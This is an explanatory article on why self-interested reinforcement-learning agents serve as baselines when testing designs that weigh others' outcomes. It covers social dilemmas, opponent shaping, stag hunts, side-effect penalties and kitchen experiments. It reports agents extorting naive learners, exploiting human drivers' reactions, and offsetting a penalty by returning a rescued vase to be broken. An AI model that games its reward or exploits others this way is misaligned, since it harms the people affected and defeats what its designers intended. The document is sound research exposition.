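# The self-interested agent as a baseline for judging AI designs that take others into account

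## Why an agent that takes others into account needs something to be compared with

An artificial agent is *other-regarding* if its objective gives weight to what happens to other agents or to people. To see whether such a design works, researchers compare it with a *self-interested baseline*, an agent that pursues only its own reward. The other-regarding agent is the *treatment*, as in a clinical trial.

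Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, and the case for the baseline is hard to follow without a few terms from that field.

### Agent, reward and policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and scoring the consequences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a loop between an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation (the state) and takes an action. It then receives a new state and a reward, which is a numerical score for the immediate consequence. Unlike a program trained to label photographs, the agent isn't given the correct answers. It learns by changing its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to get more reward.

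The quantity to maximise is the return, which adds up all the rewards from now on and counts later ones for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting affects how an agent treats others even when it has no concern for them. A far-sighted selfish agent may look after a shared resource because the agent itself will benefit later, while a short-sighted one would run it down.

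To choose well, an agent needs to estimate where each action leads. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Murphy illustrates this with a column of five squares. The game ends at the top or bottom square, and only reaching the bottom square gives a reward, which is 1. If γ = 0.9 and the agent plays as well as possible afterwards, moving down from the square just above the goal has a Q-value of 1, and moving down from the middle square has a Q-value of 0.9. Moving up from the middle square has a Q-value of about 0.73, because the agent then has to walk back. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value goes straight to the goal.

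Q-learning builds these numbers from experience. After each step, it shifts the old estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value available in the next state. In a small world, the estimates fit in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Larger worlds have too many pairs for a table, so a deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the state. Bista dates the public breakthrough to 2015, when the company DeepMind showed that a DQN could learn to play many Atari video games from the raw pixels. Two other common methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C), adjust the policy directly. All these methods train the agent to increase its reward, so anything the reward leaves out has no direct influence on the result.

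### Gridworlds, seeds and ablations

Much of the evidence comes from gridworlds, which are boards where agents move one square at a time. Murphy's column is a very small gridworld. Gridworlds take little compute to run, and an observer can see exactly who did what to whom, which is rarely possible in a realistic simulation.

Training involves a lot of chance. The network starts from random values, the agent tries random moves to explore, and the environment may have random events of its own. A *seed* is the number that fixes this randomness for one training run. The same program can behave quite differently under another seed, and Murphy warns that this variation makes it hard to draw valid conclusions from an experiment. Researchers therefore train with several seeds and report the spread, though they do not always do this well. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide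 to running such experiments, argues that common practice yields weak statistical evidence.

An *ablation* is a run of the same system with one part removed or changed. Removing the concern for others from an other-regarding agent is an ablation that leaves a self-interested baseline. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recommends repeating ablation comparisons over several random seeds and tuning the baseline as thoroughly as possible. A badly chosen learning rate or reward scale can make the baseline look worse than it is and the new method look better.

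### The general form of an other-regarding objective

Many other-regarding designs fit one formula:

U = own reward + w × others' outcome

U is the quantity the agent maximises. The *caring weight* w sets how much one unit of another's outcome counts relative to one unit of the agent's own reward. The two count equally at w = 1, while at w = 0.1 the agent gives up one unit of its own reward only if others gain more than ten.

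*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in a kitchen where the agent loses one point for every action. The agent has to collect ingredients from a fridge, and closing the door afterwards takes one extra step. If the door stays open, the remaining food spoils and the next agent cannot make its meal. Suppose, for illustration, that the next agent would lose 20 points as a result, and that the first agent gives this loss a weight of w. By closing the door, the first agent loses 1 point but prevents a weighted loss of 20w, so closing it is worthwhile when w exceeds 0.05. At w = 0, closing it is a pure loss. As this reasoning suggests, the agent with the ordinary reward left the fridge open in the experiment, and the agent that gave both outcomes equal weight closed it.

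Designs define "others' outcome" differently. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use the return that later users of the environment can expect. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) estimates the other agent's prospects as what the learning agent could expect if the two swapped places. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it observes of the others.

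The notation varies as well. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) starts from a formula whose two weights add up to 1. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) expresses the balance as an angle, a measure taken from social psychology. Multiplying the objective by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, so only the ratio of the two weights matters, and each version converts to w.

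| Work | Objective | w | Self-interested setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues | α₁ × own + α₂ × others' | α₂/α₁ | α₂ = 0 |
| Wei and colleagues, basic form | α × own + (1 − α) × other's | (1 − α)/α | α = 1 |
| Bussmann and colleagues | β × own + (1 − β) × other's | (1 − β)/β | β = 1 |
| *Interaction-aware Decision-making* | cos φ × own + sin φ × other's | tan φ | φ = 0° |

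A "selfishness" β of 0.25 means w = 3, so the other's outcome counts three times as much as the agent's own. An angle of 45° means w = 1.

Some designs are not weighted sums, such as those that penalize an agent when rewards are unequal, whoever is ahead. Mohamed and colleagues cover these cases by writing the objective as the agent's own reward plus a "social term" of any form. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) calls this kind of combination the standard approach in its field. Deleting the social term has the same effect as setting w to 0.

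The other-regarding agent maximises the discounted sum of (own reward + w × others' outcome). When w = 0, the second term drops out, leaving the discounted sum of the agent's own rewards, which is the return G from the start of this section. The Q-values and the best policy are therefore the ordinary ones.

This is why researchers treat the self-interested agent as the default. Standard training produces such an agent when nobody adds anything to make it consider others. Wei and colleagues observe that in standard training with several agents, each agent changes its policy only to maximize its own reward, and liken this to the rational actor of classical economics. The word "selfish" describes the objective and doesn't imply ill will, since the agent in the kitchen leaves the fridge open only because closing it takes an extra step.

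### Social dilemmas

Indifference to others is harmless in many tasks but harmful in a *social dilemma*, where each agent does best by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone acts that way. Mohamed and colleagues define the version that unfolds over many steps, in which the policies that are best for each agent individually leave everyone with less than a cooperative arrangement would, but a single defector could exploit that arrangement.

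Two gridworld games are standard examples. In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only while the river is clean. Cleaning it earns no points, so every agent would rather leave it to others. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby and never return to a patch that has been stripped bare, so picking quickly gets more apples now but ruins the orchard later.

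*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) reports that independent learners, which train on their own rewards and treat the other agents as part of the environment, commonly reach poor collective results in social dilemmas. Using pairs of agents, Wei and colleagues compared a treatment that combined altruism with a preference for equal rewards to an "egoism" baseline in which each agent received only its own reward. In a hard version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, the treatment pairs together collected 0.31 points per time step and the egoistic pairs 0.12, averaged over ten seeds. In Harvest the scores were 0.72 and 0.49, but this result carries much less weight because Wei and colleagues trained every method there on the same single seed.

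### What the treatment alone leaves open

Suppose a robot with w = 0.5 shares a room with a cat, as in an experiment by Bussmann and colleagues, and goes a thousand episodes without hitting the cat. The robot may be acting out of concern for the cat, but it may also be too slow to reach the cat, or its task may give it no reason to go near. Watching another thousand episodes would not show which explanation is right, because the robot would avoid hitting the cat in all three cases.

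Testing a self-interested robot (w = 0) in the same room helps explain why the other robot never hits the cat. If the other robot is just too slow to hit the cat, or its task never takes it near the cat, the self-interested robot will not hit the cat either. If the self-interested robot hits the cat in 300 of 1,000 episodes, neither speed nor the layout of the room can explain the difference, since both are the same for the two robots. The baseline also guards against the opposite mistake of dismissing a feature that works. A robot with the added feature that hits the cat in 20 episodes is an improvement on a baseline that does so in 300, even though its result would look like a failure on its own. If the baseline also hit the cat in 20, there would be no sign that the feature had any effect.

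What the experimenter wants to know is therefore a difference:

effect of the feature = outcome with the feature − outcome without it

The baseline supplies the last term, an estimate of what would have happened without the feature. Unlike researchers who run clinical trials, researchers who work with software can copy the subject. A *matched baseline* is identical to the treatment except for the feature under test, and the most direct way to get one is to set w to 0 and leave everything else unchanged.

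(The word "baseline" has two other meanings in the same literature. In policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO and A2C belong, it is a quantity that the algorithm subtracts from the return to make learning steadier. In work on side effects, a "baseline state" is a state of the world against which researchers measure an agent's impact; "reference state" is the less confusing name.)

In the Cleanup runs, judging by behaviour alone could lead us to mistake a self-interested agent for a self-sacrificing one. All ten runs of the egoistic baseline ended with one agent cleaning the river for no direct reward while the other ate nearly all the apples. Wei and colleagues give these pairs an equality score of 0.34, which means the poorer agent received about a sixth of the joint reward. That is probably enough to make cleaning worthwhile, since there are soon no apples for anyone if nobody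 cleans the river. Ten further runs, in which each agent received the average of both agents' rewards, also ended with one cleaner and one free rider. We therefore cannot tell from one agent's hard work whether it gives weight to others. Both agents cleaning is better evidence, since it happened in nine of the ten treatment runs and in none of the egoistic ones.

Setting w to 0 does not guarantee a purely self-interested baseline, because the designer may already have included a penalty for harming others in the agent's "own reward". The choice of baseline also depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. Wei and colleagues ran their egoistic agents alongside agents that shared their rewards and agents averse to inequality. Bussmann and colleagues added a DQN with a hand-written penalty for harm, which indicates what is achievable when the designer knows in advance what to forbid. A difference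 between an agent and its baseline is evidence of concern for others only if it is larger than the variation between seeds and nothing else about the two agents could have produced it.

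## What "self-interested" means for an artificial agent

Setting w to 0 determines what an agent maximises, but not what it knows about others or how far ahead it looks. The agents researchers call "selfish" differ widely on both points, and some treat others much better than the rest do.

### Four agents with the same objective

Suppose a self-driving car wants to move into a lane where a human driver is coming up from behind. For illustration, say the car loses 2 points if it lets the driver pass first and 100 if they collide. If it cuts in, it loses nothing but makes the driver brake, and the driver loses 5. The four agents below all have w = 0, so their objectives don't include the driver's 5 points.

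An *unaware* agent does not perceive the driver. It changes lanes whenever its route requires it, and avoids a collision only if the driver brakes.

An *obstacle-avoiding* agent treats the driver as a moving object that will keep the same speed. It waits for a safe gap, so in the example it accepts the 2-point loss. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes this as the typical approach in autonomous driving and finds it too cautious. Such cars may never merge onto a highway, or may get stuck at four-way stops.

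A *predicting* agent works out what the driver is trying to do, but only to forecast the driver's actions better. If the driver seems about to leave at the next exit, the agent plans to move over when the driver exits, but it waits if the driver seems set on staying in the lane.

A *shaping* agent also takes into account that its own move will change what the driver does. Dragan sets this out as a calculation in two steps:

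driver's response = the action that is best for the driver, given the car's manoeuvre

car's choice = the manoeuvre that is best for the car, given the driver's response

The shaping agent cuts in because the driver's best response is then to brake. The agent saves 2 points and the driver loses 5. When people shared a simulated road with a car that planned this way, the car earned significantly more reward than one that treated them as obstacles. This kind of planning can also help the other driver. At an intersection where the car did better if the person went first, it began to back up, which made it safer for the person to go.

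How considerate a treatment looks can depend on which of these agents is the baseline. In the simulations in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018), the "selfish (baseline)" car was a shaping agent. It merged into a small gap, making the driver behind it brake, and turned left in front of an oncoming driver. The treatment added a penalty for the inconvenience the car caused, and the gap grew as the weight on this penalty rose. Sun and colleagues point out that selfishness did little harm when cars merely predicted people's plans and kept out of the way, but became a problem when cars began to exploit people's reactions. Their courteous car is clearly more considerate than a shaping agent, but it might look pushy next to an obstacle-avoiding agent that hardly ever merges.

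A shaping agent's advantage over people may also fade. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) reports that a common method for influencing people works at first, but that people adapt to it over repeated interactions.

Unlike these agents, a *spiteful* agent wants to harm the driver, because its w is negative. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as a "terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences", meaning one held for its own sake. Spiteful and shaping agents both cut in, so we can't distinguish them by the merge alone. Suppose the car could then brake for no reason, losing 1 itself and making the driver lose 4. For a self-interested agent, this is a loss of 1. For an agent with w = −0.5, it is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = +1, so the agent brakes. An experimenter who used this agent as the baseline would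 overstate what concern for others achieves, because part of the difference would come from removing spite. Experiments often leave such agents out. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, for example, covers only agents whose preferred split of rewards gives neither side a negative share.

### Short-sighted and far-sighted agents

Foresight makes little difference to how a selfish car treats a driver it will never meet again. But if the same two cars meet at the same merge every morning, giving way today may benefit the selfish car tomorrow. The standard model of this situation is the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players repeatedly choose between cooperating and defecting. Each cell below lists the agent's points first and the other player's second.

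| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. In a single round, a player scores 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so two selfish players both score 0, when each would have scored 1 if both had cooperated.

Repetition changes the calculation if the other player reacts. Suppose the other player follows *grim trigger*, cooperating until the agent defects and then defecting forever. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An agent that defects earns 2 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating therefore earns more when 1/(1 − γ) > 2, or γ > 0.5. A short-sighted agent with γ = 0.3 defects and a far-sighted one with γ = 0.9 cooperates, although both have w = 0.

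*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives such conditions for agents that learn by trial and error. If cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, grim trigger requires γ > c/b. A more forgiving strategy, *win-stay, lose-shift*, cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. It requires γ > c/(b − c). With the payoffs above, γ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. If b were 3, any γ above 0.5 would be enough. Geng and colleagues find that grim trigger is fragile when players occasionally make random moves and that win-stay, lose-shift is more robust.

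A selfish agent can have reason to cooperate even with a player that has no memory, if the environment reacts to defection. Geng and colleagues also study a game in which mutual cooperation keeps a shared environment productive and any defection degrades it for the next round. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3 in the productive state but only 1 in the degraded state, unconditional cooperation is stable among selfish agents with γ above 0.5. The orchard in Harvest gives far-sighted agents a similar reason for restraint.

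These conditions determine when cooperation can last, but not whether selfish learners will reach it. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that ordinary Q-learning can lead to cooperation from a policy of always defecting. Their agents remember only the last round and start by overestimating the value of cooperating. At first both players defect every time, and their estimate of the value of defecting falls as they learn how little it earns. Once it falls below their estimate for cooperating, they begin to cooperate after each round of mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so the two outcomes alternate. Eventually the estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls too, and the players settle on win-stay, lose-shift. A deep Q-network reached the same strategy after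 about 6,000 iterations.

The proof applies to self-play, where both players use the same table of Q-values and so tend to change their behavior together. It also requires a low rate of random exploration. In the experiments, no run ended in cooperation when agents explored 20% of the time.

Too little exploration can also mislead an experimenter. Geng and colleagues show that learners may appear to cooperate even in a one-round game, where defecting is always better, simply because they have not explored enough to correct their estimates.

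When selfish sellers cooperate to keep prices high at their customers' expense, economists call it collusion. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where several competitors used them.

### Opponent shaping

An independent learner does not account for its partner's learning. In *opponent shaping*, a selfish agent accounts for that learning and tries to steer it.

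*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the best-known early method. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected return when the two agents have policies θ₁ and θ₂. An ordinary or "naive" learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change agent 2 is about to make to increase its own return. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, agent 1 can influence what agent 2 learns.

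Foerster and colleagues tested this on a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. Most of the LOLA learners adopted tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Both types of learner were trained to maximise only their own return. However, a LOLA agent needs its partner's policy parameters, or an estimate of them, and assumes that the partner is a naive learner even when it is another LOLA agent.

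*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why shaping leads to cooperation. The paper found that a learning-aware agent starts by *extorting* naive learners, which means making cooperation worthwhile for them but keeping most of the gain.

For example, with the payoffs in the table above, suppose that an extorter cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.5 after it alone defected, 0.3 after it alone cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. Against a partner that always cooperates, the extorter averages 1.29 points a round and the partner 0.43. If the partner always defects, both soon get 0 a round. A partner that learns from its own reward will therefore learn to cooperate, even though it earns much less than the extorter.

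In the long run, this strategy gives the extorter three times what its partner gets. Two extorters can both achieve that only if they both get 0, so they end up in mutual defection. Each would get more by cooperating, so training can move both of them toward cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues observed this change when they trained two extorters against each other. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection.

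### Cooperation from ordinary selfish training

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without using a special learning rule like LOLA's or dividing them into naive and learning-aware agents. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs in the table above. Each agent was a small neural network that took the whole history of the current game as input and was trained only on its own reward.

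An agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent received no information about which type of opponent it had.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods, A2C and predictive policy improvement (PPI). With A2C, each agent was an independent learner. PPI trains a network to predict how a game will continue. The agent then simulates 15 rounds ahead and shifts its choices towards actions with higher simulated returns. Across 10 seeds, both methods led to mutual cooperation between the learning agents.

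To find out why, Weis and colleagues rebuilt the process in stages with PPI agents:

1. **Best response.** They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to work out during a game what it was facing and to switch to the most profitable reply. Against a player that always cooperates, for example, the best reply is to defect. The network's weights do not change during a game, so the agent adapts only by using the history it has seen. This is called in-context learning.
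2. **Extortion.** They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen agent adapted to whatever paid best, the new agent could push it into cooperating on unequal terms. The extorter earned about 0.9 points a round, and about 1.25 when they repeated this stage with A2C.
3. **Mutual cooperation.** They let two extorters train against each other. Within each game, each pushed the other towards cooperating more. Training then reinforced the change from one game to the next, and the pair came to cooperate.

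In the full experiment, these effects occur together. The fixed strategies give agents a reason to stay adaptable, and this adaptability lets other learners extort them. Since all the learners are in the same position, they pressure one another and end up cooperating.

Two ablations support this account. In the first, agents were told at the start of each game whom they were facing, so they didn't have to work it out during play. They saw either the fixed strategy's probabilities or a signal that the opponent was another learner. In the second, agents trained only against another learner, so they had no reason to become adaptable. Both ablations ended in mutual defection. All agents had w = 0 in the main experiment and the ablations, so the difference in cooperation came from what they could observe and whom they trained with.

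When Weis and colleagues repeated the third stage with A2C, the agents first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later fell back into defection, depending on the seed. The game's fixed length also limits the result. Perfectly rational selfish players who knew that the game had 100 rounds would defect in the last one, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. Their experiment therefore shows how these learners behave, which may differ from how an ideal selfish reasoner would.

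### When caring about a partner pays

In the *stag hunt*, an agent can earn more for itself because it gives weight to its partner. Two players each choose between hunting a stag, which requires both of them, and foraging, which is safe. A player who hunts alone gets hurt.

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| Agent forages | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains nothing by letting down a partner who cooperates. The agent does best by making the same choice as its partner, whether that is hunting or foraging. The game therefore has two equilibria, outcomes where neither player gains by changing its choice alone. Both players prefer the one where they hunt, but learners often settle on foraging because a little doubt about the partner makes hunting too risky.

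Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked what happens if one of the agents cares about its partner's reward. Let p be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the partner will hunt. A selfish agent expects 2p − 2(1 − p) from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts only if p is above 0.75. For an agent with caring weight w, the expected values are:

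hunting: p(2 + 2w) + (1 − p)(−2 + w)

foraging: p(1 − 2w) + (1 − p)(1 + w)

Hunting is better when

p > 0.75 / (1 + w)

At w = 1, the threshold is 0.375, half the selfish agent's. If the partner hunts, the agent's foraging lowers the partner's payoff by 4 points, from 2 to −2, and a caring agent takes this into account. If the partner forages, the partner gets 1 whatever the agent does, so caring about the partner makes no difference.

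The threshold affects what the agents learn to do. In the model that Peysakhovich and Lerer use, each agent acts on its current estimate of p, then updates it after seeing what the partner did. If both start above their thresholds, both hunt, become more confident and keep hunting. If both start below, they settle on foraging. If only one starts above, the outcome depends on how fast each learns. The table shows how often each case occurs if the starting estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

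| Pair | Both start by hunting | Both start by foraging | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One with w = 1, one selfish | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both with w = 1 | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Making one agent care thus halves the share of pairs that are certain to end up foraging. The caring agent also benefits, because it earns 2 points a round when both hunt and 1 when both forage. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that caring about the partner makes the better equilibrium easier to reach in any two-player stag hunt of this form. In their simulations of the simple game, one caring agent was almost as effective as two.

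The benefit depends on the setting. In five-player stag hunts, a caring agent greatly improved the group's chances when it was at the centre of a star-shaped network, where it was everyone else's only partner. When everyone played with everyone, a single caring agent had little influence. It also helped little on a small grid where the stag chased the nearest player, because during early exploration the chased player tended to meet the stag alone and learned to avoid it. Peysakhovich and Lerer add that the partner must be able to learn, and that in a social dilemma a partner may exploit a caring agent.

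A selfish shaping agent may also be able to reach the better equilibrium. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that 90% of the baseline runs settled on the safe option in repeated stag hunts between language models. It also reports that shaping can resolve such coordination failures.

### Does cooperation require regard for others?

Suppose that a treatment with w = 1 cooperates in some game and an independent learner with w = 0 does not. This shows that cooperation requires regard for others only if every self-interested agent would have behaved like that independent learner, but some selfish learners do cooperate. The A2C agents of Weis and colleagues were independent learners, and they cooperated when they trained with a varied set of opponents. Bertrand and colleagues obtained cooperation from plain Q-learning with a memory of one round.

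The stag hunt also shows that concern for others need not reduce an agent's own reward. A selfish baseline may have learned as well as a selfish agent can with its partner and still earn less than the treatment. So if the treatment earns more for itself, the baseline is not necessarily flawed. A designer who wanted only to maximise their own agent's earnings might choose a positive w.

The original comparison still supports the narrower claim that giving weight to others increased cooperation for this type of learner, in this game and with these partners. To argue that a selfish agent could not have cooperated as much, researchers would have to test more capable selfish agents, with a long memory, a high γ and experience of varied opponents.

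Even if such an agent cooperates as much as the treatment, it may do so only with partners that can lower its reward if it defects. The learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues cooperated with one another but extorted naive learners. In a two-player version of Cleanup, they split the cleaning fairly with one another but got naive partners to do the larger share. An agent that gave weight to its partner's reward would have a reason to treat the naive learner well too.

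## Compared with what: a selfish agent, an idle agent or no agent

A considerate agent can leave others better off than a selfish one would, but worse off than if there were no agent. Suppose a warehouse worker gets 10 units of benefit a day when no robot shares the building. With a selfish robot, which takes the nearest trolleys and blocks the aisles, the worker gets 4. With a considerate robot, the worker gets 8, which is 4 more than with the selfish robot but 2 less than with no robot.

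Someone who asks how the robot does "compared with the default" could mean either figure, or the worker's result with an idle robot or one that moves at random. Suppose the worker gets 9 with the idle robot, which is still in the way, and 5 with the one that moves at random.

| Compared with | Worker gets | Considerate robot | Selfish robot | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish robot | 4 | +4 | 0 | effect of the concern for others |
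| Idle robot | 9 | −1 | −5 | effect of the robot's actions |
| No robot | 10 | −2 | −6 | effect of bringing in the robot |
| Random robot | 5 | +3 | −1 | effect of choosing actions over drawing lots |

The relevant row depends on the decision. A company that will buy a robot anyway and wants to know whether the considerate model is worth the money needs the first row, while a worker deciding whether to accept a robot at all needs the third. The comparison with the idle robot helps explain the 2 units of harm, since 1 comes from the robot's presence and 1 from what it does.

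The two robots differ by 4 in every row, because the same number is subtracted from both within a row. The percentage reduction in harm does depend on the row. Concern for others cuts the harm by 67% (from 6 to 2) when measured against no robot, and by 80% (from 5 to 1) when measured against an idle robot.

### Reference states

Some designs build a comparison into the agent's own reward. The aim is to prevent side effects, which are changes to the world that the task does not require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form as

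total reward = task reward − β × distance between the current state and a reference state

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference state is the state of the world that counts as "no effect", and they compare three ways of choosing it.

The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began. If this is the baseline, the agent is penalized for every lasting change, including changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the food off the belt first. They call this *interference*.

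The *inaction* state is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is no longer penalized for it. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of the belt and break. The vase is broken in the inaction state, so the agent is penalized for the rescued vase as a deviation. The agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to stop the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

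*Stepwise inaction* compares the world with how it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for each effect, at the time it causes the effect, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. This baseline can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent skipped its latest action. The usual remedy is to simulate doing nothing for many more steps, once from the state after the drop and once from the state without it, and to compare the two futures.

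That remedy still misses some cases. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore recommends comparing the agent with one that has been idle since the start of the episode, in which case the door stays shut and the vase survives. This brings back the incentive to offset, which is useful when it makes the agent close the door but harmful when it makes the agent put the vase back on the belt.

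Doing nothing is also hard to define for some machines. On a winding road, a car that does nothing will crash. A penalty relative to stepwise inaction would therefore not apply when the car spills coffee on its passenger, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash too. Following the road would be a better default, but a designer would have to specify such a default for each task.

The reference state is part of what the agent maximises, so changing it changes how the agent behaves. A baseline agent is a second agent that the experimenter trains and runs separately. Changing the baseline agent affects what the experimenter can conclude, but not how the treatment behaves.

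Krakovna and colleagues used both in their 2018 experiments. They trained agents in small gridworlds with various penalties, and one with no penalty. They scaled performance so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the harmful one, and averaged it over 20 seeds. The table shows results for penalties based on *relative reachability*, which is how much harder it is, on average, to reach other states from the current state than from the reference state. The versions shown count longer routes as harder.

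| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase on a belt | 0.98 | near 1 | 0 | near 1 |
| Box that can get stuck in a corner | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

In the box test, the agent without a penalty took a short cut that left the box stuck, and all three reference states prevented this. In the other two tests, the unpenalised agent mostly behaved well, and a badly chosen reference state made the behaviour worse. Without the unpenalised agent for comparison, an experimenter who saw the sushi disappear from the belt might have concluded that the penalty was too weak, when the penalty was the cause.

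### The kitchen experiments

The kitchen agent of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues is judged by what it leaves behind for whoever comes next. It works alone until it finishes. The others then act, following fixed policies that they do not adapt. The agent's reward is

before finishing: α₁ × own reward

on finishing: α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × F(final state)

The weights α₁ and α₂, which they call "caring coefficients", again give w = α₂/α₁. F measures how good the final state is for later users. Let V be the return that one possible later user can expect from a given state. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues define F in three ways:

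- the average of V(final state) over the possible users
- the lowest V(final state) among them
- the average of whichever is lower for each user, V(final state) or V(starting state)

The third version uses the starting state as the reference state. The agent loses reward if it leaves a user worse off than at the start, but gains nothing by leaving the user better off.

The three versions lead to different behavior in an example where six agents enter a room by different doors and take turns playing with a doll. With w = 0, the first agent walks off with the doll. With w = 10, the first version makes it leave the doll close to most of the others, and the second makes it choose the spot that is best for the agent furthest away. The third makes it put the doll back where it was, because leaving it anywhere else would make things harder for one of the six.

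The third version does not rule out harm. In a preprint of the same work, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that the best policy might still cause damage and then do just enough good to make up for it. The agent also receives F only on finishing, so it may prefer never to finish if the others' prospects are poor. For the first version, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if every step reduces the agent's reward, finishing is always possible and there is no discounting.

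The main comparison uses the first version with w = 1 in four kitchen scenarios, where every action again costs 1 point:

- **Salad.** This is the fridge test described earlier, where the first agent can spend a step on closing the door.
- **Peanut.** Cooking contaminates the kitchen. Cleaning takes one step and is enough for most cooks. Disinfecting takes two, and the next agent needs it because of an allergy.
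- **Salt.** The next agent needs the salt shaker, which the first agent can put back on a high or a low shelf. The first agent is tall and the next one is short.
- **Cookies.** The next agent will need a hot oven, which takes two steps to preheat. The first agent has no use for the oven.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested three agents. The first had the ordinary reward, with w = 0. The second was based on the 2020 method of Krakovna and colleagues, but without the method's reference state. It planned only for its own future tasks, so it prepared the kitchen as if it would do the next job itself, with its own abilities. The third was the considerate agent.

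Each cell below gives the extra steps for the first agent, then for the next one. Zero means the agent needed as many steps as it would have needed from the starting state without considering anyone else. The sign ∞ means the agent could not complete its task.

| First agent | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Plans for its own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
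| Considerate | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

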